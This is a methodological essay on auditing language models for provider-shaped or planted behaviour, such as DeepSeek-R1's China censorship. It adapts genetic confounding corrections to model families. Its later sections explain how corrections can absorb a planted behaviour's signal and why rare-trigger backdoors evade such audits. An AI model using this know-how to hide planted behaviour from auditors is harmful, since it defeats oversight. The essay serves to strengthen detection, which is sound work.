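*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Alireza Arbabi and Florian Kerschbaum of the University of Waterloo, is the study that found DeepSeek-R1 unusual on topics sensitive in China. Arbabi and Kerschbaum look for what they call proprietary alignment, which is behavior that a provider has shaped to suit its own objectives. This category is broader than planted behavior because the behavior need not be secret. Their method uses neither family labels nor an inflation factor.

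They tested eight systems from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cohere's Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large, Mistral Large, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 (one on DeepSeek's own service and one on Amazon's Bedrock platform), and two versions of Meta's Llama 4 (Llama 4 Maverick, also on Bedrock, and the public chatbot Meta AI Chat). They used GPT-4o to write 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States, and 50 about Meta.

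A separate embedding model, INSTRUCTOR, turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar content would get similar lists. The distance between two answers is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. For question i and model j, out of K models, the deviation is the average distance to the answers of all the other models:

δ(i, j) = [sum of distances from j's answer to the other models' answers] / (K − 1)

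The model's overall score is the average δ over all the questions. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the suspect's average is higher than that of the reference set, which Arbabi and Kerschbaum call the baselines.

An answer can be distant from the others only in style, so the researchers added a second measure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite separately rated each answer on a ten-point scale from neutral to fully censored. For each question, the researchers subtracted the median rating of the other models from the suspect's rating, then took the median of these differences. The last column of the table shows how far this median exceeded the same figure for the baselines, based on GPT-5.2's ratings.

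| Questions | Suspect | Suspect's distance | Baselines' distance | t | Excess in judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1, own service | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 14.87 | 6 points |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1, own service | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 1.40 | 0 points |
| Meta | Meta AI Chat | 0.0520 | 0.0272 | 7.34 | 2.75 points |

The deviations on China and Meta were highly significant, but the one on the United States was not (p = 0.08). Three other embedding models led to the same conclusions.

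The team also tested the method on behavior they had trained in themselves. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on answers from DeepSeek's own service mixed with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with DeepSeek's share set at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They trained each version for 12 passes through the data and measured its deviation on the China questions during training. Models trained with a larger DeepSeek share deviated more, and the difference was detectable after a single pass. This is good evidence that the method responds to the strength of a trained behavior. The test is less informative about false alarms because the team did not train a version on Claude's answers alone, which would have shown how much deviation fine-tuning causes by itself.

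### The same model on two services

DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's platform did not deviate on the China questions, with an average distance of 0.0286, about the same as Claude's. Llama 4 Maverick did not deviate on the Meta questions, although Meta AI Chat did. These pairs are in effect comparisons between very close relatives, and they suggest that something in the provider's own service caused the deviation.

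In DeepSeek's case, one cause could be a filter outside the model. When Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent 646 politically sensitive topics to DeepSeek's API in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, it sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1's censorship as partly learned by the model and partly added by filters on the company's servers.

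Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found much more censorship in the model itself and report that it persists when people run the downloadable version privately. They wrote 30 questions in each of 96 categories, and in 66 categories the model censored all 30, usually with a stock statement praising China. This is hard to reconcile with how ordinary the model looked on Amazon's platform. The two studies used different questions and perhaps different settings, but neither tested whether that explains the disagreement. An auditor should at least record which service supplied the answers, because a service's filter can cause faults that aren't in the model's weights.

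### Treating every model as the suspect

Arbabi and Kerschbaum checked their method by treating each of the eight models in turn as the suspect and the other seven as baselines. The distance test flagged only DeepSeek's own service on the China questions and only Meta AI Chat on the Meta questions. The 14 negative results are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a very unusual baseline can hide a suspect that is only slightly unusual. When Claude was the suspect on the China questions, for example, the baselines included DeepSeek-R1, whose large distances raised the average that Claude had to exceed.

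The US questions are a better test because nobody expected any model to stand out. At the 5% level, eight tests should produce 0.4 false positives on average. The distance test flagged two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (t = 5.60) and Meta AI Chat (t = 3.63). Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute both results to style. Because neither judge flagged any of the eight models, they recommend using the distance test for screening and a judge for confirmation.

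The judge has a clean record, but it can also miss misbehavior. Its excess rating on the US questions was exactly zero for every model, so the test had little chance of flagging anything there. Because the measure is a median over questions, it will usually stay at zero if a model misbehaves on fewer than half of them. The suspect in the twelve-model example, with a rate of 0.40, would probably pass.

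The t-test's sample explains the distance test's false positives more simply than style does. The t-test treats the questions as its sample, so it can show that Claude's answers to questions like these are reliably further from the others, and with enough questions it will detect even a tiny difference. Showing that Claude differs more than models normally differ from each other would require a sample of models.

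The formula from the twelve-model example does use models as its sample. Applied to the average distances that Arbabi and Kerschbaum report, it gives DeepSeek-R1 a score of about 22 on China and Meta AI Chat a score of about 11 on Meta. On the US questions, Claude scores 1.7 and Meta AI Chat 1.8, both below the 1.94 needed for significance at the 5% level with seven baselines. The formula therefore keeps the two main findings and removes the two false positives. The calculation is approximate because the distance between two models counts toward the scores of both.

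Genomic control gives a harsher result. The squares of the eight t values on the US questions have a median of about 12.3, which makes λ about 27. Dividing the t values by √27, or 5.2, reduces DeepSeek-R1's on China from 14.87 to 2.9, which is still significant, and Meta AI Chat's on Meta from 7.34 to 1.4, which is not. But eight overlapping tests are far too few to estimate λ, and there were only half as many questions about Meta, so the inflation there was probably smaller. The example mainly shows how much a correction can depend on assuming that inflation is uniform.

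Arbabi and Kerschbaum anticipated the objection that models differ from each other anyway. They argue that a diverse set of baselines already includes such differences, so only an unusually large deviation stands out. The two false positives suggest that their test does not allow for enough of this variation. They also argue that general differences between models would appear on every subject, whereas DeepSeek-R1 deviated on China and not on the United States. This stronger argument rules out an unusual writing style as the main cause, but not a background trait limited to one subject, which could be common among models from the same country.

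### Which models to include

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the reference models did. All four reference models were American, so the result can't show whether DeepSeek's models are unusual among Chinese models.

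In a later NIST evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, censored its answers in Chinese about as often as an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, but relatively little in English. If an auditor added Kimi to the reference set, DeepSeek-R1 would probably look less unusual in Chinese but still stand out in English.

Adding outside models can also show that a behavior is more common than it seemed. Naseh and colleagues distinguish local censorship, which is specific to one model, from global censorship, which most models share. They examined 1,156 existing prompts on subjects sensitive in China, many of which DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many were requests for harmful help that happened to mention China. An auditor who tested only DeepSeek-R1 would have mistaken ordinary safety training for political censorship.

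Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that treating each model in turn as the suspect can't reveal a bias that the whole reference set shares. Their seven baselines might agree closely because they were trained on similar data. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the method, treated the baselines' consensus as a substitute for the truth. The later version describes the baselines only as a reference, which is easier to defend.

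### How many independent models a reference set contains

Arbabi and Kerschbaum assume in their statistical tests that the models are independent. Two pairs among the eight share a base model, so the assumption fails even without considering similarities between families.

The effective number of models measures how much this matters. Suppose that each of n models has the same variance σ² and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

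(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

Independent models would give σ²/n. The correlated models are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The expression in square brackets has the same form as Devlin and Roeder's inflation factor, with models in place of gene copies. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. If r is 0.5, even a thousand models are worth fewer than two.

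Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to five small models in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*. Each model judged whether 63,529 Linux software packages were related to cryptography. If the votes had been independent, the number of "yes" votes per package would have had a variance of 0.378. The actual variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large, so the five models carried as much information as 5/3.1, or about 1.6, independent models. This estimate is probably too low, because accurate models agree on correct answers anyway.

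Correlating the models' errors avoids most of this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. They made ten judges by giving five open-weight models two styles of prompt each, and also tested three leading models from different companies.

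| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | 5 small models | 0.52 (votes) | 1.6 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 (errors) | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 (errors) | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 (errors) | 1.4 |

Question difficulty explains only a little of the correlation between models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions that human annotators found about equally difficult, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

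Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different providers, and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between leading models and small open-weight ones, the correlation was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. An auditor may therefore gain more by including models of different ability than by including more companies.

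Ignoring the correlation can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 questions and tested whether the judges preferred one group of responses to another. For one category of question, the result was significant in 79% of the sets when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each question once.

How much the correlation between baselines harms an audit depends on whether the suspect shares it. If seven baselines have r = 0.5 and the suspect is unrelated to them, they provide only as much information about the average as 1.75 independent models, so their average is less certain than it looks. They also resemble each other, which makes the normal spread between models look too small. Together, these errors inflate the suspect's score by a factor of about 1.7, so a score of 5 should be about 3. The score of 23 in the twelve-model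 example has the same weakness, because the seven reference models come from only two families.

If the suspect is correlated with the baselines as strongly as they are with each other, the shared part cancels when the auditor subtracts the baselines' average, and the score needs no such correction. This is why siblings make good controls even though they provide little independent evidence. The right value of r also depends on the behavior. The figures in the table come from tasks with right and wrong answers, and refusals or political opinions may be more or less correlated, so an auditor should estimate r from the same kind of prompts used to test the suspect.

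## Adjusting for a model's position in an embedding

Comparing a suspect model only with its siblings requires a correct family label for every model, and no single label fits a merged model or one distilled from another family. Genomic control needs no labels, but it applies the same correction to every behavior. Principal-component correction avoids both limits by giving each individual a position on a few continuous scales of ancestry. An auditor could do something similar with a model embedding, a short list of numbers that places a model near others that respond alike. The main danger is that the suspect's position may already reflect the behavior under investigation.

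### How principal-component correction works

A principal component is a direction along which the members of a population differ most. In *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies*, Price, Patterson and colleagues (2006) introduced EIGENSTRAT, a method that uses these directions to summarize ancestry.

The analyst starts with a table of many genetic variants in many people, subtracts each variant's average, and rescales the variants to make rare and common ones comparable. The analyst then calculates the covariance between every pair of people. The leading eigenvectors of this covariance matrix are the axes of ancestry, and each person has a coordinate on each axis. Among European Americans, the first axis seemed to run from northwest to southeast Europe.

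The analyst then removes whatever the coordinates can predict. If gⱼ is person j's count of a variant and aⱼ is that person's coordinate on an axis, the adjusted count is

gⱼ − γaⱼ, where γ = Σ aⱼgⱼ / Σ aⱼ².

The analyst repeats this for each axis and adjusts the trait in the same way. The test uses the correlation r between the adjusted variant and the adjusted trait:

test statistic = (N − K − 1) × r²

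where N is the number of people and K the number of axes.

In the chopsticks example, the first axis would separate the two populations almost perfectly. Removing what it predicts from each person's carrier status would in effect subtract the average for that person's population, 80% or 20%. The false association would disappear, as it does when the analyst compares people within each population.

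Price and colleagues tested the method on simulated studies with 500 patients and 500 controls from two populations. The first population supplied 60% of the patients and 40% of the controls. The table shows how often each method reported an association at p < 0.0001.

| Variant | No correction | Genomic control | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, typical difference between populations | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
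| Harmless, frequency of 80% in one population and 20% in the other | 85% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Causes the disease | 51% | 30% | 49% |

Principal components did much better than genomic control on harmless variants that differ sharply between populations, and they lost little ability to find real causes.

A second simulation is more worrying for an auditor. Half of the patients, 250 in all, came from a population that supplied no controls. The method still avoided false positives, but it detected only 27% of the real causes, the same share that a study without those 250 patients would have detected. The adjustment had in effect removed them from the study. It would do the same to a suspect model that sits alone at the end of an axis, because that model has no matching controls either.

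The correction assumes that a few axes are enough to describe ancestry, that the markers capture the confounder, that the confounder's effects are roughly linear, and that the trait under test does not shape the axes.

### Building coordinates from a model's answers

Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, describe a way to compute model embeddings without access to weights. A researcher puts the same m prompts to every model, r times each. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the researcher averages the lists from repeated answers to the same prompt. The distance between models i and k is

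D(i, k) = (1/m) × √(Σⱼ ‖x̄ᵢⱼ − x̄ₖⱼ‖²)

where x̄ᵢⱼ is model i's average answer to prompt j. A technique called multidimensional scaling then finds a small number of coordinates for each model that reproduce these distances as closely as possible. The resulting map is the data kernel perspective space.

With classical multidimensional scaling, this calculation is equivalent to finding the principal components of the models' average answers. An auditor could therefore use the coordinates in place of ancestry axes in EIGENSTRAT's second step. This use is an inference from genetics, since the perspective-space papers use the coordinates to predict models' properties, not to remove background. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's audit also measured distances between embedded answers, but treated a large distance as the deviation itself.

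Averaging discards some information. A model that gives one of two opposite answers at random can have the same average as a model that always gives a neutral answer. Helm and colleagues suggest comparing whole distributions of answers when such differences matter.

*Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) mainly proves consistency, meaning that the estimated map approaches the one that unlimited repeats would produce. For a fixed set of models and prompts, this happens as the number of repeats, r, grows. If the number of prompts grows too, it is enough that the average variance of the answers, divided by r, shrinks to zero. These theorems show that the map becomes stable, but not that it measures ancestry.

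A newer paper, *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026), bounds the error when the number of answers is finite. Under its assumptions, the error is at most roughly proportional to n/√(mr) for n models, m prompts and r answers per prompt. With a fixed number of prompts, r must therefore grow faster than n² to guarantee an accurate map, so doubling the number of models requires more than four times as many answers per prompt. In a test with Google's Gemma 2 2B and two prompts, the formula for r gave about 300 answers per prompt for 8 models and about 17,600 for 35. An auditor may need far fewer, since Helm and colleagues made useful predictions in their 2024 experiments with one answer per prompt.

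The 2026 guarantee covers models whose average answers fall into a fixed number of groups, each of which grows as the collection grows. This suits a collection with a few base models that each have many fine-tunes. A suspect model with a behavior no other model shares is a group of one, so the guarantee does not cover it.

### What the coordinates can predict

Helm and colleagues created 550 versions of Llama 2 7B Chat by placing a different sentence before every prompt. Half of the sentences described the statistician R. A. Fisher's scientific work, and half described his support for eugenics. The researchers mapped the versions using their answers to 100 questions about Fisher. They then predicted how often each version would say yes to a separate question, whether Fisher was great, from the rate for its nearest neighbor on the map. The predictions improved as the researchers added models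 and prompts. Because answers to other questions can predict a behavior, an auditor cannot keep that behavior out of the coordinates just by leaving out the question that reveals it.

Another experiment compared the map with recorded ancestry. It used 58 base models, fine-tunes and merged models, and predicted each one's toxicity and bias in three ways: from the average of all the others, from the models directly linked to it by fine-tuning or merging, and from its nearest neighbor on the map. With enough prompts, the nearest neighbor gave the smallest error.

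A map of answers may therefore describe a model's background better than its family tree does. But for each trait, Helm and colleagues drew the prompts for the map from the same dataset they used to measure the trait, so the map used to predict toxicity already contained toxic answers. The experiment does not show that a map built from other prompts would predict toxicity equally well.

### When the suspect becomes a component

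The smallest example of the problem has ten models and one behavior. The suspect always shows the behavior and scores 1, while the other nine models never show it and score 0. If an auditor computes the first component from this behavior alone, the calculation goes as follows.

The average score is 0.1. Subtracting it leaves −0.1 for each of the nine ordinary models and 0.9 for the suspect. The squares of these numbers add up to 0.9, so dividing by √0.9 gives a component of length 1, with coordinates of about −0.105 for the ordinary models and 0.949 for the suspect. The slope γ is also 0.949. The adjusted scores are

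- ordinary models: 0 − 0.949 × (−0.105) = 0.1
- suspect: 1 − 0.949 × 0.949 = 0.1.

Every model now has the same score. The component was the suspect's deviation, and removing it left nothing to detect.

Geneticists rarely face a problem this severe because they use so many markers. Price and colleagues analyzed 116,204 variants in European Americans and found four that were falsely associated with the ability to digest milk as an adult. When they recomputed the axes without those four variants, the variant they had used to infer the trait, or any others nearby, the results hardly changed.

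Even with many markers, a few small regions of the genome can distort the axes. *Genome-wide association study for empirically derived metabolic phenotypes* reports that markers from one very small region dominated some of the leading components, so the researchers had to modify the analysis. In *European American Stratification in Ovarian Cancer Case Control Data*, the components highlighted three local regions, including the lactase gene, which affects milk digestion. People usually inherit neighboring variants together, so a block of them can act like one marker counted many times.

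Prompts on the same subject can form a similar block. Suppose an auditor gives ten models 1,000 prompts, and the planted behavior changes the suspect's score by 1 on 50 of them. This contributes a squared deviation of 50 × 0.9 = 45. If the models belong to two families of five that differ by 0.1 on every prompt, the family difference contributes 1,000 × 0.1² × 2.5 = 25. The first component would mostly separate the suspect from the other models, even though the planted behavior affects only 5% of the prompts. Removing the first two components would remove all of the suspect's deviation.

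A person's genotype is fixed before a trait develops, so a disease cannot alter the markers a geneticist uses to infer ancestry. But an auditor measures a model's answers after any planting, so the planting may have changed them. Coordinates computed from the suspect model's weights have the same weakness, because fine-tuning changes the weights too.

One partial remedy is to compute the axes and slopes from the reference models alone, then add the suspect to the finished embedding. Helm and colleagues point to existing techniques for adding a model this way, with a small loss of accuracy. In the ten-model example, the nine ordinary models do not vary, so there is no component to remove and the suspect keeps its score of 1. Price and colleagues similarly removed 39 people with unusual ancestry, but they dropped those people from the study altogether, whereas an auditor must add the suspect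 back.

The suspect's answers still determine where it lands. In the earlier example with twelve models, family A showed the odd behavior at an average rate of 0.60, families B and C at 0.20, and the suspect from family C at 0.40. Suppose a coordinate puts family A at 1 and the other two families at 0. The reference models then follow the line

expected rate = 0.20 + 0.40 × coordinate.

If the embedding places the suspect at 0 with its siblings, its expected rate is 0.20 and the auditor sees an excess of 0.20. If the odd behavior shifts the suspect's position halfway toward family A, its expected rate becomes 0.40 and the excess falls to zero. The auditor would then conclude that the suspect behaves as its background predicts.

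### Building the map from unrelated prompts

Building the coordinates from prompts unrelated to the suspicious behavior should reduce the circularity, but several experiments suggest that it won't remove it. An auditor investigating political bias, for example, might use questions about cooking, arithmetic and travel.

Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama 2 7B Chat on questions and answers from Yahoo, and included political material in the training data of 25. They then tried to identify those 25 from their positions on the map. Ten political prompts worked about as well as 50 prompts on subjects absent from all the training data. Each unrelated prompt was less informative, but with enough of them the classifier still beat chance. The researchers suggest this is because training on politics changes a model's word choice even on other subjects, and because the subjects themselves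 overlap.

In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026), the researchers studied this problem more formally. They call a prompt orthogonal if it reveals no difference between the classes of model that a researcher wants to tell apart. Suppose one kind of difference separates the classes, and a randomly chosen prompt has probability ρ of being orthogonal. The chance that all m prompts are orthogonal is

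ρᵐ.

If 90% of possible prompts are orthogonal, the chance that 50 randomly chosen prompts all are is only about 0.5%. That helps a researcher trying to detect the difference. But an auditor who wants a map free of the behavior needs all 50 to be orthogonal, and may not get that even when most possible prompts are.

Truly orthogonal prompts also seem to be rare. The researchers tried to detect political training data, a hidden instruction to recommend natural and time-tested remedies, and access to confidential company documents. In all three tasks, prompts designed to be unrelated still allowed classification better than chance. The researchers also developed a way to sort prompts automatically, but its groups matched the designed ones at only 0.15 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sorting improved classification, but it is not accurate enough to certify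 that a prompt is orthogonal. It also needs models whose class is already known.

Subliminal learning is another reason for caution, because it shows that a model's preference can leave traces in outputs that seem unrelated to it.

Whether a weak trace matters depends on how much else varies. If nine models answered the unrelated prompts identically and the suspect differed by only 0.01, rescaling would produce the same component as before, and the correction would remove the planted behavior completely. In a varied collection, differences between families would probably dominate the first few components, and the trace would appear in a later one. An auditor could leave that later component out of the correction if the first few are enough to describe ancestry.

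Unrelated prompts can also miss shared family traits that the auditor needs to correct for. Two families might answer cooking and arithmetic questions alike, while one developer has trained its whole family to avoid political questions. A map built without political prompts would place the two families close together, and an ordinary model from the family that avoids politics would look suspicious. Prompts closer to the suspected subject would separate the families, but a model's position on the map would then also reflect more of any planted behavior.

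An auditor could run the correction with both kinds of prompt. A deviation that remains in both cases is stronger evidence than one that remains only with the unrelated prompts. If the deviation disappears when the auditor adds related prompts, either the behavior belongs to the family's background or the correction has removed the signal of a planted behavior. Neither version helps detect a behavior planted in the family's base model or a backdoor whose rare trigger appears in none of the prompts.

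### How many dimensions ancestry needs

Principal-component correction assumes that a few axes summarize ancestry. An analyst may need up to K − 1 axes to separate K distinct groups. Yao and Ochoa's main finding in *Limitations of principal components in quantitative genetic association models for human studies* is that more complicated relationships require more axes.

Yao and Ochoa compared principal components with mixed models, which are regressions that let related individuals have correlated outcomes. They simulated traits with known genetic causes, using both simulated populations and three real collections of human DNA from around the world, and tried up to 90 components. Both methods worked well on simulated populations with simple ancestry. When the simulation added 20 generations of family relationships, no number of components they tried produced reliable p-values. A mixed model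 with no components did, and it was also better at finding the traits' genetic causes.

The real data resembled the simulated families. Analysts commonly remove close relatives before using principal components, so Yao and Ochoa removed 5% to 10% of each sample to eliminate all pairs of fourth-degree or closer relatives. Principal components still did worse than the mixed model. Yao and Ochoa concluded that a large number of distant relatives, not a few close ones, caused the failure.

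Collections of AI models may look more like these families than like a few separate populations. In a family tree like Granite's, each new branch can introduce changes that only its descendants share. If so, the number of axes needed will grow with the number of branches. But the 2026 guarantee for the perspective space assumes that the number of dimensions stays fixed. Acharyya and colleagues base this assumption on patterns in their simulations and say future work should relax it.

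Helm, Ohata and Priebe found that a single dimension was enough in all three of their tasks. But each task used variants of one model, and the classes differed by design in one way, or in two for the confidential documents, which covered finance and personnel. The result doesn't show how many dimensions an auditor would need to describe hundreds of models with different bases, datasets and post-training.

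Adding more axes hurts the analysis when the collection is small. With 12 models and nine axes, the N − K − 1 in EIGENSTRAT's formula falls to 2. Similarly, when Yao and Ochoa reduced a simulation from 1,000 people to 100, extra components made the results much worse. An auditor with a dozen models therefore can't solve the problem by keeping every component, and each one added could also absorb the suspect's deviation.

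The number of prompts matters too. Price and colleagues needed about 5,000 markers to correct fully for two moderately different populations when the tested variant differed sharply between them, and 100,000 when the populations were ten times more alike. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006) gives a formal test for whether a component reflects real structure or noise, and shows that the ability to detect structure changes abruptly as the amount of data increases. Nobody appears to have measured the corresponding thresholds for prompts and model families. Model families may differ more than European populations do, in which case far fewer prompts would be enough.

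A correction with the right number of axes can still fail if the relationship between position and behavior is not linear. Suppose three groups of equal size have coordinates of −1, 0 and 1, and refuse a certain request at rates of 5%, 5% and 95%. The best-fitting straight line predicts −10%, 35% and 80%. An ordinary model in the middle group would appear to refuse 30 percentage points less often than expected. Such abrupt changes are plausible in language models because developers often train them to refuse a whole category of request. The perspective-space experiments also give some reason for caution. When Helm and colleagues fitted a line relating a model's position to the amount of political data in its training, it explained 37% of the variation. They used the nearest neighbor rather than a line to predict toxicity and bias.

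### Small errors in the height studies

Studies of European height show the error that can result when a correction removes most of the stratification but not all. Geneticists had estimated the effect of each variant on height, mostly from the GIANT consortium's combined study of 253,288 people. They added up the effects to calculate a genetic score for each population. The scores differed between northern and southern Europe by more than expected by chance, which the geneticists took as a sign of recent natural selection.

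Two groups repeated the analysis with the UK Biobank, a large British study with a more uniform design. Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, found that the evidence for selection became much weaker or disappeared. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, reached a similar conclusion.

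Sohail and colleagues describe how the earlier evidence seemed stronger when geneticists included many variants whose individual effects were not statistically significant. Stratification can produce the same pattern because it slightly exaggerates the effects of variants that are more common where people are taller. These errors all point in the same direction, so they add up in the score.

An auditor could make the same mistake by adding up many small deviations. Suppose that, after correction, a family difference of 0.01 remains on each of 1,000 prompts, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference is far too small to notice on any one prompt, but it adds up to 10 across all of them, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 3.2. An ordinary model from that family would therefore score more than three standard deviations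 above expectation.

Later studies found that the problem persists. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* reports that Tan and colleagues compared ordinary association studies with studies of differences within families. On average, about 40% of the genetic effect estimated by the ordinary studies was unrelated to the within-family estimate. The share was about 10% for height and over 60% for cognitive function. Smith and colleagues examined a large study of education that included only people of European ancestry and adjusted for ancestry components. Its errors still followed the difference between northern and southern Europe.

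### Release dates and undisclosed training data

Some confounders may not appear in an embedding. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of calendar time. Newer model families need less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but so could training data, which developers have increasingly chosen to resemble the benchmarks. Architecture and data changed over the same period, so a simple comparison of old and new models can't separate their effects.

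A suspect's release date could mislead an auditor in the same way. If language models in general have become more willing to discuss some subject, a new suspect will differ from older reference models even if nobody planted anything. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models of the same generation make more similar errors, which is consistent with such shifts. The embedding may capture part of the change, but the auditor usually knows the release date and can include it directly in the regression.

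Yao and Ochoa's results support recording known confounders in this way. They simulated traits that depended partly on an environment shared by people in the same place or ethnic group. A mixed model that included the true groups was usually much better at finding the genetic causes than a model that relied on components, although its p-values were often less reliable. By analogy, an auditor should record each model's developer, release date and the service that supplied its answers. Price and colleagues found signs of differences in laboratory treatment in their third component. The auditor's equivalent might be a hidden system prompt or a different sampling setting.

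Adjusting for the date works only if the reference set includes models from about the same time as the suspect. If the suspect is newer than all of them, the auditor must extend a trend beyond the data, and the suspect again has no matching controls. König and colleagues also warn that the same change in training can have different effects in different families, so an average trend may be wrong for the suspect's family.

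Training data is harder to adjust for because an analyst must observe a confounder to correct for it, and developers often keep their data secret even when they publish the weights. A map of answers can reveal some differences in training data, as the experiments with political material show, but only those that affect answers to the chosen prompts. In the twelve-model example, the suspect's developer might have used an ordinary dataset that no other developer used and that happened to raise the rate of the odd behavior by 0.20. That would explain the suspect's entire excess, and no adjustment based on the other eleven models could distinguish this accident from planting.

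## Modeling the relatedness of every pair of models

A few principal components can't describe a collection in which many members are close relatives, and such collections are common. In the Nord-Trøndelag Health Study in Norway, about 81% of participants are related to another participant at least as closely as first cousins are, according to *Scalable and Robust Regression Methods for Phenome-Wide Association Analysis*. Many language models are closely related too. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) collected 2,934 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and about 60% were fine-tunes or merges of other models. A mixed model handles such data by using the relatedness of every pair of members.

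### The mixed-model equation

The basic equation adds one term to an ordinary regression:

y = Xα + xβ + u + ε

- **y** is the list of trait values, one for each individual.
- **X** holds the covariates, such as age and sex, and **α** holds their effects. X usually includes a column of ones, so that α also contains the average.
- **x** is each individual's count of the tested variant, and **β** is the variant's effect, which the analyst wants to know.
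- **u** is the random effect, the part of the trait that relatives tend to share.
- **ε** is noise that is independent for each individual.

Nobody can observe u directly, but the analyst can say how its values should vary together:

u ~ N(0, σ²ᵤK) and ε ~ N(0, σ²ₑI)

Here N(0, …) is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the covariance after the comma. K is the relatedness matrix, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two siblings have a large entry in K, so their values of u tend to be high or low together. The analyst estimates the variances σ²ᵤ and σ²ₑ from the data, usually by finding the values that make the observed traits most probable. If relatives are no more alike than strangers, σ²ᵤ is close to zero and the equation becomes an ordinary regression.

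In a study of many AI models, y could be how often each model shows a behavior, X could include size and release date, and x could record which models received a certain kind of training. This is an inference from how the method is used in genetics.

Schraiber, Edge and Pennell (2024), in *Unifying approaches from statistical genetics and phylogenetics for mapping phenotypes*, showed that geneticists who compare people and biologists who compare species use versions of this same model. The main difference is how they fill in K. Geneticists usually calculate it from measured variants:

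Kᵢⱼ = Σₗ g̃ᵢₗ g̃ⱼₗ / [2pₗ(1 − pₗ)]

where g̃ᵢₗ is person i's count of variant l minus the average count, and pₗ is the variant's frequency. Two people who carry the same rare variants get a high value. Animal breeders, who often lacked genetic data, calculated K from pedigrees. Biologists who compare species use the length of the history that two species shared before they separated. An auditor has counterparts to all of these, because records of descent resemble a pedigree and similarities between models' weights or answers resemble measured variants.

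The derivation assumes that a trait results from many small changes. This may be true of a habit that drifts a little with each round of fine-tuning, but it fits a planted behavior poorly, because a single round of training can introduce the whole behavior.

### Why it handles close relatives better

Schraiber and colleagues explain the difference between the two corrections by splitting the data along the principal components of the relatedness matrix. Write vⱼ for the j-th component and vⱼ·x for the amount by which x varies along it. The estimated effect of the variant is

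β̂ = Σⱼ wⱼ(vⱼ·x)(vⱼ·y) / Σⱼ wⱼ(vⱼ·x)²

Ordinary regression gives every component a weight wⱼ of 1. Principal-component correction sets the first few weights to 0 and leaves the rest at 1. A mixed model sets wⱼ to 1/λⱼ, where λⱼ is the variance that relatedness and noise together produce along that component. It never discards a component, but it gives less weight to a comparison when shared ancestry could easily have produced the difference.

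The twelve-model example has three families of four models. If the family and individual parts of a behavior each have a variance of 0.01, the variance is 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05 along a component that separates families and 0.01 along one that separates siblings. A difference between siblings therefore gets five times the weight of a difference between families.

Suppose a collection has two families of 50 models and dozens of sibling pairs. The variance along a large family's component is 0.51, while for a pair it is 0.03. An analyst who keeps only the first few components will capture the large families but miss every pair. The mixed model uses all the components, so it accounts for each pair too.

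In simulations by Schraiber and colleagues, one principal component worked as well as a mixed model when the sample had only two groups. When the samples came from a branching tree with 20 populations, adding components reduced the false positive rate but never brought it down to the intended 5%, while the mixed model did. This agrees with Yao and Ochoa's results on distant relatives.

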